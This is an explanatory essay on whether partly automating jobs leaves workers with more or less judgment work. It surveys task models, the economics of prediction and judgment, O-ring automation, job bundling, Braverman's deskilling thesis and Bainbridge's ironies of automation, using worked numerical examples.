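# Does automating part of a job leave people with more judgment work or less?

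## Tasks, jobs and what counts as judgment

In partial automation, machines take over some of the tasks in a job and people keep the rest. Researchers disagree about how this changes the work people keep. Some expect people to move to higher-level work, setting the aims and handling the hard cases while machines do the routine work. Others expect people to be left with the tasks that were too awkward to automate or that cost too little to be worth automating.

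Radiology shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a radiologist's work includes spotting anything abnormal on a scan, comparing it with the patient's history, judging its urgency, telling the physician and signing the report. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because software would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. The software did arrive: the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. Radiologists are nonetheless in higher demand than before, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. (An aging population is part of the reason, so the shortage is weak evidence about what the software did to the job.)

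Suppose software took over detection altogether. The radiologist would still decide how urgent each case is, talk to physicians and sign off, so the job would seem to involve more judgment. But with the same task automated, the hospital might instead have the radiologist approve a stream of machine-drafted reports in a few seconds each, and the sign-off would become a formality.

### The task model

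Labor economists often describe production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A job is then a bundle of tasks that one worker must be able to do, and automation removes some of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, distinguish three effects. The displacement effect is the direct loss of tasks, as when software that finds lung nodules takes that work away from radiologists. The productivity effect works in the other direction, because when scans become cheaper to read, physicians order more of them, and demand rises for every part of the process that still needs a person. The reinstatement effect is the appearance of new tasks that people do better than machines, such as deciding what happens when the software and the radiologist disagree.

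In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers labor's share of income and may lower demand for labor even as it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both labor's share and demand for labor. Using industry data, they attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement of workers by automation (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

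The model covers how much work is left for people much more fully than what that work is like. For example, arbitrating a disputed scan and labeling images to train the next version of the software are both new tasks, so they count equally as reinstatement.

Autor (2026) points out in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that the difference between a task and a job doesn't matter in models where all labor is alike and tasks are independent. It starts to matter when occupations tie tasks together, because the same task then plays a different role in each occupation. Exposure scores, which rate a job by the share of its tasks that a technology could do, mostly ignore this. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes an alternative from Demirer and colleagues, who model production as a chain of steps. AI takes over runs of adjacent steps, and firms build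 new jobs from the steps that are left. Narrower jobs let people specialize but take more coordination. So the employer decides, after automation, how to combine the remaining work into jobs. The result also depends on which tasks are automated, since a job that loses its easiest tasks ends up very different from one that loses its hardest.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also points out that the basic model is static and that most versions of it assume frictionless labor markets with full employment. These models describe where workers end up but not the years it takes them to get there.

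### Three senses of judgment

Economists who write about AI often give the word "judgment" a narrow meaning, which is working out what a decision-maker wants. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from a standard choice under uncertainty. Someone picks an action $x$ from a set $X$, and the payoff $u(x, \theta)$ depends on a state of the world $\theta$ that nobody knows for certain. Given a prediction $s$, the best action solves

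$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x, \theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s).$$

Better prediction makes the probabilities, $F$, more precise, while judgment supplies the utilities, $u$. Textbook decision theory takes $u$ as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering it.

One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank 490 dollars and refusing a genuine one costs 10 dollars in goodwill. The bank should then refuse whenever the chance of fraud is above 2%. If refusing a genuine payment costs 50 dollars instead, the threshold rises to about 9%. When software correctly puts the chance of fraud at 5%, the bank should refuse the payment in the first case and approve it in the second, so the right decision depends on the costs of each mistake as well as the software's prediction.

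If a machine reports that a liver mass is 66.6% likely to be benign, 33.3% likely to be malignant and 0.1% likely not to be real, someone still has to judge the value of doing a biopsy and of doing nothing in each case. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether that judgment falls to the radiologist, someone later in the process, or the holder of a new job that merges radiology and pathology. A hospital could therefore need more judgment while its radiologists exercise less.

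Deciding a case that rules do not settle is a different activity, because the goal is clear and the difficulty is knowing how to reach it. When a scan fits no familiar pattern, for example, everyone still wants the right diagnosis. Autor's slides present a model of this work that goes back to the economist Luis Garicano. Less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the exceptions up to more knowledgeable "solvers", and every request takes some of a solver's time. The solvers' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they cannot write it down in advance as instructions. Older computers needed explicit rules, so almost by definition they could not do this work. AI systems learn from examples and pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, so the lack of explicit rules no longer protects this work from automation.

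The effect on people then depends on which layer the machine enters. In Ide and Talamàs's extension of the model, a firm can put AI workers under a human solver, who sees only the exceptions. It can also put human workers under an AI solver, so the machine handles the hard cases and people keep the routine ones. Autor calls the extension formally elegant but "profoundly reductive". It is more useful for showing possible outcomes than for predicting which will occur.

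Checking may involve no open question. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used a language model to score all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, by whether the worker produces an output (execution) or judges one (evaluation). Proofreaders and accountants were classed as relatively routine evaluators, who compare work with a fixed standard, while oral surgeons and mathematicians were classed as non-routine executors. Among white-collar occupations, the routineness of a job explains only about a fifth of the variation in how much of it is execution. Gan's "evaluation" is broader than checking because it includes diagnosis. Even people find it hard to separate execution from evaluation. Four human coders who scored the same 200 statements differed from one another by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale.

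These activities are likely to change separately when a machine takes over execution. A bank can set its payoffs once and apply them to a million payments, so the need for goal-setting does not have to grow with volume, but the need for checking does. In Gan's illustration, machines check a fifth of all output and staff have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles and the staff stays the same size, the checked share drops to 40%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory on this limit in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling with computing power, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They also reject the assumption that judgment stays human, arguing that AI systems that plan and act by themselves take over much of it, though people still state the intent and verify the result.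 Their argument is theoretical, and how fast the checked share falls depends on how much of the checking machines can do reliably.

Automation may also affect some judgment skills more than others. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) distinguish preference-setting from verification competence, the ability to evaluate output. They expect verification competence to erode without practice but see no obvious reason why preference-setting should. They describe the evidence of erosion as early and contested.

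Even in the economists' narrow sense, judgment includes two skills. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), tools that replace implementation skill always raise the value of spotting something worth improving. They raise the value of knowing which action suits a given situation only if workers do not cut their own effort too far in response. The shift away from implementation skill can also change who makes the decisions in a team.

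### Four measures

Researchers rarely observe judgment directly, so studies use proxies. The most natural one is the share of working time spent on judgment, which researchers tend to estimate from task lists. Gan's average execution share for white-collar occupations, 62%, is a weighted average of ratings in which O\*NET's core tasks count double, and it doesn't use measured working time. Time is also a poor guide to importance, since the most important decision of the week may take a minute.

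Another stand-in for judgment is the expertise a job requires. In Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which has interviewed several thousand workers at a time since 1986, people say what qualification they would need to get their current job today. Davies, Felstead and colleagues report in *Are Skill Requirements Still Rising?* that 20% of workers needed a degree in 1986, 31% in 2006 and 46% in 2024. Employers have raised their entry requirements, but the share of workers whose type of work took more than six months of training rose from 32% to 41% and then fell back to 33% over the same years.

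Gallie, Felstead and colleagues use the same survey in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* to measure task discretion, or workers' authority to decide. Their four questions cover how much influence people have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. The share of employees with significant discretion fell from 44% in 2012 to 34% in 2024, and higher-skilled workers shared in the decline after 2017. So British jobs came to demand more education while workers had less say over their work. Neither trend isolates the effect of automation, and only 32% of the people selected in 2024 gave an interview, but one measure clearly cannot stand in for the other.

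Pay is the easiest measure to observe and probably the furthest from judgment, because it depends on how many other people could do the job. A tool that lowers the expertise a job requires widens the pool of applicants and pushes the wage premium down, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* explains. Removing the non-expert tasks narrows the pool and pushes the premium up. Autor's example of the first pattern is ride-hailing, where technology removed the need for expertise but not the labor. Drivers still spend the week driving, so a measure of time shares would show almost no change, while a measure of required expertise would show a large fall. Gan finds that employment grew more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations in every period since 2012, yet execution has a positive coefficient in the wage regression.

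### A forty-hour week

The measures can diverge even with perfect data. Suppose two workers each handle ten cases in a 40-hour week. Each case needs one hour of judgment and three hours of execution, so each worker does 10 hours of judgment and 30 of execution. A machine then takes over two of the three execution hours in each case, which frees 20 hours per worker. Three things could happen next.

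| | Workers | Cases per week | Judgment hours per worker | Judgment hours in total | Judgment as a share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| Each worker takes twice the cases | 2 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Freed time goes to checking the machine | 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| Employer dismisses one worker | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

If the workers take on twice as many cases, their judgment work doubles by every measure. If they spend the freed time checking the machine instead, their judgment work stays at 10 hours a week, unless checking counts as judgment, which would raise it to 30 hours, or 75% of the job.

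When one of the two workers is dismissed, the one who stays has a job with twice as much judgment in it, identical hour for hour to the job of someone who took on twice the cases. But the total amount of judgment work has not grown, because one worker now does what both did before. A survey of employed people would record the same increase in judgment per job in both situations, because it would not reach the person who left.

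Real cases will usually fall somewhere between these. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the extra work that comes with handing over a task. The worker has to check the result and redo the task when the check finds an error. If checking takes half an hour per case, the machine errs in one case out of ten, and the worker catches every error and redoes the two hours of work by hand, a case takes 2.7 hours on average instead of two. The worker then completes about 15 cases a week, with about 15 hours of judgment, compared with 20 hours if the machine were flawless.

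Twenty is also the maximum caseload. Automating a share $s$ of the hours multiplies the caseload by at most $1/(1-s)$, or 2 when $s$ is one half, however fast the machine gets. Autor's slides include a similar calculation for the whole economy, from Jones and Tonetti. Software is about 2% of US output, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2% if other tasks substitute poorly for it.

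Reaching the ceiling requires enough extra cases and workers who can turn execution hours into judgment hours. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) reports that most of the literature lets workers move effort between the tasks of a job at no cost, and that only one of the papers it surveys, by Cavounidis and Lang, makes the move possible but costly. However, someone who makes good decisions for ten hours a week may not be able to do so for twenty.

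## The view that automation moves people up to judgment

Anyone who expects automation to move people up to judgment must explain why the hours it frees would go into judgment, when they could as easily go into checking or be lost when a colleague's job is cut. Economists have offered three main explanations, and a 2026 book adds a fourth, based on how firms design jobs.

### Computers and rules

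Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, base their argument on the fact that older computers needed explicit rules. They call a task routine if someone can write down its rules. Bookkeeping and watching the temperature of a steel finishing line are routine. Persuading a client and working out why two records disagree are nonroutine.

The argument has three premises. Computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in nonroutine ones. The two kinds of task are imperfect substitutes, so a firm can't make up for a lack of one by doing more of the other. And extra routine input makes nonroutine work more productive, in the way that a thorough search of past cases improves a lawyer's research. In the formal model, output is

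$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta},$$

where $L_R$ and $L_N$ are routine and nonroutine labor, $C$ is computer capital and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much nonroutine work matters. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable here, so the routine wage falls in step with the price of computing. Nonroutine pay rises relative to routine pay by about $1/\beta$ percent for every 1% fall in that price.

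If $\beta = 1/2$ and the price of computing halves, the routine wage halves and the nonroutine wage doubles. If the two kinds of work paid the same beforehand, anyone less than four times as productive in routine work as in nonroutine work would now earn more doing nonroutine work. People leave routine tasks, but the economy does more routine work than before because the added computing more than replaces their labor.

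In this model, workers can switch freely between tasks. Autor and colleagues note that if they couldn't, nonroutine work would still become more productive, but nobody would move into it.

They tested the model on US employment from 1960 to 1998, using the Labor Department's ratings of more than 12,000 detailed occupations. One rating, of how much an occupation involves directing, controlling and planning activities, comes fairly close to measuring judgment. Ranked against the jobs of 1960, the average job rose 11.5 percentile points on this rating between 1970 and 1998, and 6.8 points on mathematical reasoning. The average for routine cognitive work fell 8.7 points. These shifts were strongest in the industries that computerized fastest. They also appeared at every level of education, so better-educated workers entering the labor force can't be the main explanation. Planning and mathematics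 were already growing in the 1960s, but that growth had no significant connection with the industries that later computerized.

This is good evidence that people moved toward planning and analysis while computers spread, but weaker evidence that automation generally moves them there. Nonroutine work also includes tasks that aren't a step up, such as driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting. Autor and colleagues leave manual nonroutine work out of their formal model because they expect computers neither to replace it nor to complement it much. As a result, everyone who leaves routine work in the model moves into analysis or communication.

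The first premise is also out of date. A footnote in the paper sets aside neural networks because they had played little part in the computer revolution, and gives the example of speech software that could handle only rudimentary conversation. Today's language models converse, draft arguments and solve unfamiliar problems. The other two premises don't depend on what machines can do, so the tasks that people keep should still become more valuable. But those tasks may not be problem-solving and communication.

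### Cheap prediction

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb start from machine learning, so their argument fits current AI better. They argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction, much as computers lowered the cost of arithmetic, and that this makes judgment more valuable. By judgment they mean only working out the payoffs. *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment* (2017) quotes them as expecting people to specialize in "weighing the costs and benefits of different decisions", though they limited the claim to "many cases, especially in the near term".

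A year later, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) qualified this view further in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, showing that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgment and lowers the value of others. Their model has a safe action and a risky one, and a person who may discover either a hidden opportunity or a hidden cost in the risky one.

Suppose a company can keep selling its old product, which earns 5 million dollars for certain, or launch a new one, which earns 8 million in a good market and nothing in a bad one. The two markets are equally likely, so the launch would earn 4 million on average and the company keeps the old product. Then an employee who knows the customers well discovers something that isn't in the figures. If it would add 4 million to the launch's earnings in a good market, the average rises to 6 million and the company should launch.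 If it is a hidden cost of 4 million, the decision stays the same, because the company wasn't going to launch anyway.

If the company has a perfect forecast, this reverses. In a good market it launches by default, so finding the opportunity no longer affects the decision. Finding the cost now does, because the launch would earn 4 million instead of 8, and the company would do better to keep the old product. The forecasting software therefore shifts influence from employees who are good at finding hidden opportunities to those who are good at finding hidden costs.

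The same three economists' later model of cognitive tools seems to imply the opposite, since the ability to spot something worth improving always becomes more valuable in it. That model describes a person who improves a piece of work over many rounds, while the earlier one describes a single choice. Still, the two models have conflicting implications for which kind of judgment a worker should develop.

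Another of the 2018 results fits the optimistic view less well. Agrawal and colleagues find that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have made the decision better. Judgment takes time and effort, and once predictions are good enough, the improvement may not be worth that effort. *Artificial Intelligence: The Ambiguous Labor Market Impact of Automating Prediction* (2019) also distinguishes cases where automated prediction helps a person decide from cases where it leads to automating the decision itself. A self-driving car, an example of the second, predicts what other drivers will do and then acts without anyone weighing the pros and cons.

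### O-ring automation

The third argument is known as the O-ring argument. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes a version that Autor gave in 2015, in which the remaining human steps of a process become more valuable when machines make the other steps cheaper or more reliable. The argument doesn't depend on which steps machines are good at. Its name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which one failed step ruins the whole product, and refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

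Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's limited time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model. A job has $n$ tasks and a worker has $h$ hours. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, $q_s = a h_s$, and output is the product of all the qualities. The best plan is to divide the time equally, which gives an output of $(ah/n)^n$. The firm can rent a machine that does any task at quality $\theta$ for a fixed price. If it automates $k$ tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining $n-k$, and output becomes

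$$\theta^k \left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Gans and Goldfarb call this concentration of time the focus mechanism. With a 40-hour week and ten tasks, each task gets four hours. If a machine takes over five, each of the others gets eight, which doubles its quality. Because the qualities multiply, automating half the tasks raises output as long as the machine's quality is more than half the worker's original quality. If the machine matches the worker's original quality, output changes as follows, not counting the cost of the machines:

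| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 39 |
| 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | none left | 1 |

A firm with this machine would automate only six tasks, because a person who can spend ten hours on a task does it better than the machine. If the machine were twice as good, the firm would automate eight.

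Labor income can therefore rise under partial automation if the machines are good enough at the tasks they take, output still depends on at least one task that needs a person, and some of the gain reaches the worker. Labor income collapses when machines can do the remaining tasks as well as a person who spends the whole week on them. That standard rises as the worker concentrates on fewer tasks. In the example with five tasks left, the machine would have to do them twice as well as the worker originally did.

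Firms also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than the first. In Imas's example, automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm spends the money and still has to pay the worker. If the task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary. Long-haul truck driving is close to a one-task job, so Imas worries about truckers more than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are much higher. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds a similar pattern for a whole economy, where the first stages of automation benefit workers almost exclusively, but total wages later peak and fall while output continues to grow.

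The enormous gains in the table come from assuming that quality increases in proportion to hours, without limit. If eight hours on a task produced no better result than four, automating half the job would leave output unchanged and give the worker 20 spare hours. Most tasks presumably fall somewhere in between, and the effect of extra hours surely differs between, say, a trial strategy and an expenses form. Whether workers spend the time they save on their remaining tasks is a separate, empirical question.

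If customers buy no more than before, the firm can dismiss some workers, and those who stay may well have better jobs.

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies the model to a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job then everyone does the other 10%. A lawyer freed from document review can think harder about strategy, and a radiologist freed from routine triage can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. Gans says judgment can remain the bottleneck, the step that limits the quality of the whole, in medicine, management and professional services, but clerical workers are more likely to lose their jobs.

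AI can also help people move up without taking any task away from them. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models this in two ways. In the first model, AI tools are useful only to people with the expertise to use them, and having more of these people increases the productivity gains and reduces the effect on wage inequality. In the second, the tools change which tasks workers can do with their existing skills. Productivity then depends heavily on the tasks that few people can do, while inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A tool that let nurses make some decisions that only doctors could make before would relieve a bottleneck, but one that sent many more people into already crowded work would bring smaller gains.

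### Messy jobs

*Messy Jobs* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) focuses on how employers bundle tasks into jobs, rather than on individual tasks. Garicano is the economist behind the model of solvers and exceptions. *The task is not the job*, an essay in his newsletter Silicon Continent, calls a bundle weak when a firm can cheaply separate one task from the rest. AI then takes over that task and the human role narrows. When separation is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI helps a person who still sells the whole service.

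Unpredictable demand helps make a bundle of tasks strong. A customer service call that sounds routine may turn out to involve a much harder problem, and a manager at a Chinese customer service firm told Wu that constant switching between AI and people would cost too much. Spillovers between tasks also strengthen a bundle, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. When several contributions go into one result, it can be hard to tell whose mistake caused a failure, so clients and regulators prefer to have one person to hold responsible.

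Garicano's cases support the claim about bundles better than any claim about judgment. US travel agencies employ over 60% fewer agents than at their peak around 2000, because booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of the job. The agents who stayed moved to planning elaborate trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that automation removed the weak part of the job and left the strong one. But some of the increase could come from lower-paid agents leaving, which raises the average without changing anyone's work. In accounting, official projections show the number of accountants growing by 5% through 2034 and the number of bookkeeping clerks shrinking by 6%. If that happens, judgment will make up more of the average accounting job, but clerks who lose their jobs won't necessarily become accountants.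 In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds the same thing in theory, that bundling can protect the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

Employers also have a reason to break strong bundles apart. In a two-task model in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026), Garicano, Li and Wu find that bundling protects both jobs and workers' share of revenue. Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* that they also find productivity rises most when firms split jobs up, and that the workers who did the automated task then crowd into the remaining work and push down its price. Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers because it would leave only "shells of jobs", according to a summary of his talk in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026).

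Firms can also automate a job by removing its messy parts. Cash machines could not verify a signature or make polite conversation, as Autor, Levy and Murnane pointed out in 2003, but customers accepted the simpler service and the machines took over much of a bank teller's work. Imas describes "dark warehouses" abroad that companies designed from the ground up for machines. A job that looks impossible to automate in its present form may still disappear if the employer changes how the work is done.

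### Are the remaining tasks judgment?

Even if all of these arguments are right that the tasks people keep become more valuable or get more time, those tasks may not be judgment work.

The O-ring model treats tasks as interchangeable, so it doesn't distinguish between automating judgment and automating clerical work. An insurance claims handler might have ten tasks, five of which are decisions, such as whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay. The other five are clerical, such as chasing missing documents. If software takes over either set, the handler can spend eight hours instead of four on each remaining task. In the model, output rises by the same factor in both cases, and the handler's pay can rise in both. An employer who looked only at productivity would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

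Both earlier arguments assume that people keep the tasks that depend on something nobody can write down. Autor, Levy and Murnane argue that computers can't do work that lacks explicit rules. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that judgment is needed when nobody can describe the objective well enough to code it. Machine learning has weakened both claims. A bank that can't state its payoffs may still have years of approved and refused payments from which software can infer them. People would still have to set payoffs for new situations, but probably less often than they make decisions today.

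*Messy Jobs* doesn't depend on this, but it is also less specific about what survives. The book's description lists judgment along with coordination, accountability, tacit knowledge and human relationships. Garicano expects most careers to lie in a middle tier, where a job survives because the thinking it requires is tied to social, physical and relational tasks. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year’s letter to a young person*, the key characteristic of messy jobs is execution, meaning getting things done despite friction. The example is a building contractor who copes with late lumber, ground too muddy for concrete, and an electrician and a plumber who are quarreling. Some of that work is judgment, because no rule settles it, but a good part of it is phone calls and waiting.

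*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a chain of steps and predicts that automation will leave people with checking, a much more limited task than judgment. A worker whose steps AI has taken over needs only the skill to verify the result at the end, and for many steps verifying takes less time than doing the work. The remaining job therefore requires less skill than the one it replaced. Firms may also divide the work into narrower jobs, because they combine tasks partly to avoid leaving an expensive worker idle during a hand-off, and a less skilled worker costs less to leave idle. These predictions assume that checking needs less skill than doing, which is plausible for a reconciled bank statement but doubtful for a legal argument.

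Garicano's argument about authority is probably the best reason to expect people to keep the judgment work, because it holds however capable machines become. When a marketing department and an engineering department want the same money, someone has to decide which gets it. Contracts never cover everything, so organizations give certain people the right to settle whatever the rules leave open. Economists call these residual decision rights. Whoever holds them must be someone others can sue, fire or blame, and whose decisions others accept as legitimate. Courts, licensing bodies and company registries took centuries to make this possible for people, and no equivalent exists for AI. Garicano grants that AI could in principle acquire such standing.

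This is a reason to expect that people will keep making the final decision, at least for as long as law and custom require it, but it is little evidence of how much thought they will put into it. In Garicano's letter, a lawyer reviews an AI-drafted contract, signs it and takes responsibility, and so remains the supplier of the legal service. The lawyer could spend an afternoon on the risks to the client or two minutes looking for obvious errors. The signature is equally valid either way, and a firm that charges a fixed fee per contract makes more money from the shorter review, unless its mistakes become expensive.

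## The view that automation hollows jobs out

Some researchers think most partly automated jobs become like that of a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted contract after a two-minute review. In the oldest version of their argument, which is Marxist, the main cause of this change is the employer rather than the machine.

### Planning and doing

Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith in a naval shipyard and later in steel plants before becoming a publisher, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers always have a reason to take judgment out of most jobs. He wrote the book after noticing a contradiction in what he read about work. Writers claimed that modern jobs needed ever more education and intelligence, but sometimes the same writers complained that jobs were splitting into petty operations that bored workers.

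His explanation starts with the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage's argument that dividing a job lowers labor costs. If one person does the whole job, the employer pays all week for the skill that only the hardest part requires. Dividing the job lets the employer buy that skill only for the hours that need it.

Suppose four workers like those in the forty-hour example each do 10 hours of judgment and 30 of execution a week, without a machine. People who can do both earn $40 an hour, and people who can only execute earn $20. The four workers cost $6,400 a week. One full-time planner and three people who follow the planner's instructions can do the same 160 hours of work for $4,000. The four jobs still contain 40 hours of judgment in total, an average share of 25%, but three of them now contain none.

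Braverman thought that the engineer Frederick Taylor had turned this kind of saving into a system. As a young foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, Taylor spent two or three years fighting machinists who deliberately held back their output. He decided that the underlying cause was managers' ignorance, since he estimated that the machinists together knew ten times as much as he did. Braverman identified three principles in the system Taylor later developed. Managers collect what workers know and reduce it to rules. They move the "brain work" out of the shop and into a planning department. Then they use their monopoly of the knowledge to set each worker's task in advance, including the method and the time allowed.

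Taylor experimented on metal cutting for 26 years. A machinist at a lathe had to weigh twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed. Taylor recorded 30,000 to 50,000 tests and condensed them into a slide rule that gave the best combination. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on it. Taylor wrote that his methods would not reach their full potential until "men who are of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines, because those men would cost less.

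In Braverman's account, the division between planning and doing comes first, and machinery then makes it hard to reverse. One of his examples is the layout worker in a heavy steel shop, who held the best-paid craft there and marked each plate with the cuts, holes and bends shown on the blueprint. Busy shops first gave the simplest marking to lower-paid workers. In the 1950s, drafting rooms began drawing each piece on a transparency that was projected onto the steel, so the layout worker only had to focus the image and trace it. Later, numerical control used coded instructions on a tape to guide the cutting torch, which moved both layout and the flame cutter's skill to the office.

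Braverman blamed the hollowing out of jobs on employers' wish for control and cheap labor. He did not think the machines made it necessary, because a small group of workers with engineering knowledge could run an automatic factory and share the interesting and dull work among themselves.

His most useful evidence came from James Bright of Harvard Business School, who looked at factories from the manager's side. Bright studied thirteen of the most automated production systems of the 1950s and ranked mechanization on seventeen levels. The skill that operators needed rose over the first four levels, where the worker still controls the tool. It then declined, and dropped steeply once machines could adjust their own actions. One plant with 700 maintenance workers needed only three or four electronics specialists per shift, though many people had expected maintenance work to make up for the loss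 of skill. Bright's study is good evidence about the people inside those plants, but it leaves out the engineers elsewhere who designed the equipment.

### The deskilling debate

Braverman's choice of cases is an obvious weakness. Machinists, layout workers, bakers and butchers all had a craft to lose, so a history of their trades was likely to find a decline. In his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, John Bellamy Foster replies to critics partly by pointing out that much of the later research confirmed Braverman's conclusions. Most of that research is further case studies, which could have the same selection problem. But Foster also cites a statistical study of American jobs in the 1960s, which found that positions with little control over the work tended to expand while positions with a lot of autonomy declined.

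Autor, Levy and Murnane found that planning work grew in the same decade. Both findings can be right if a growing number of managers did the extra planning while other people's jobs became more tightly controlled.

Critics also accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, a charge that Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) revisits. Braverman had anticipated this charge. He wrote that he enjoyed working as a craftsman but had always been a modernizer, and that he felt nostalgia only "for an age that has not yet come into being", in which workers would understand and control scientific production.

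That answers the charge about his motives, but it doesn't settle what to compare modern jobs with, because many of the people who took routine jobs had never been craftsmen. Taylor had argued that a laborer who learns to run a machine has moved up. The sociologist Michel Crozier later made a similar argument about French offices, which had about 900,000 workers in 1920 and 1.92 million in 1962. Crozier conceded that most of the work had become duller and less prestigious. But he estimated that the 600,000 men of 1920 had been replaced by 350,000 supervisors and 250,000 highly qualified staff, and that the 650,000 women who had joined would earlier have been laborers, seamstresses or maids.

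Braverman replied that Crozier treated women as people for whom any job is good enough. His better argument was that new industrial workers came largely from farming, which he counted as the most widespread craft, so a growing economy could hide a long decline in skill. The two sides were partly measuring different things, since an occupation can require less skill than it used to while most people entering it get more skilled work than they had before.

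Braverman accepted that the average scientific content of work had risen, and said this was true almost by definition, although the most common objection to his argument is that he ignored the skilled jobs that new technology creates. He claimed that the new knowledge went to engineers and managers, and that the mass of workers gained nothing from it. In the example of the four workers, the planner could take a degree in statistics and raise the group's average skill without changing the other three jobs.

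The existence of new skilled jobs doesn't refute Braverman unless enough people get them. Foster makes Braverman's claim hard to test by saying that other forces may modify the trend toward deskilling but that the trend exists nonetheless. The claim can be checked, however, as a forecast that most jobs will need less and less skill. British survey data fit that forecast poorly, since the share of workers whose type of work took more than six months' training was about the same in 2024 as in 1986. Degree requirements rose over those years, but Braverman argued that employers often use diplomas to screen applicants even when the work has become no harder. The fall in British workers' discretion since 2012 is closer to what he expected.

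### The operator in the control room

Automation can also hollow out jobs when nobody is trying to cheapen them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) about the operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument is mostly about what people can do with their hands, memory and attention.

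The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These tasks are usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

Operators who take over from automation need skills that the automation has stopped them from practicing. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time only monitoring the plant may control it like a beginner. That person also can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling.

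Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people retrieve it well only if they use it often. They build it up by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone does little. An operator in an emergency also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but a breakdown leaves no time for this. Since the plant is probably misbehaving, the operator also needs more skill than usual.

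Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much either, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge concludes that even an attentive monitor has "an impossible task". The company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the monitor can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to run the plant, it is unclear why it should prevail when the monitor and the computer disagree.

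Plants in the early 1980s still had operators who had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated systems depended on these operators' skills, which later generations would lack. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Possible remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift or regular simulator practice.

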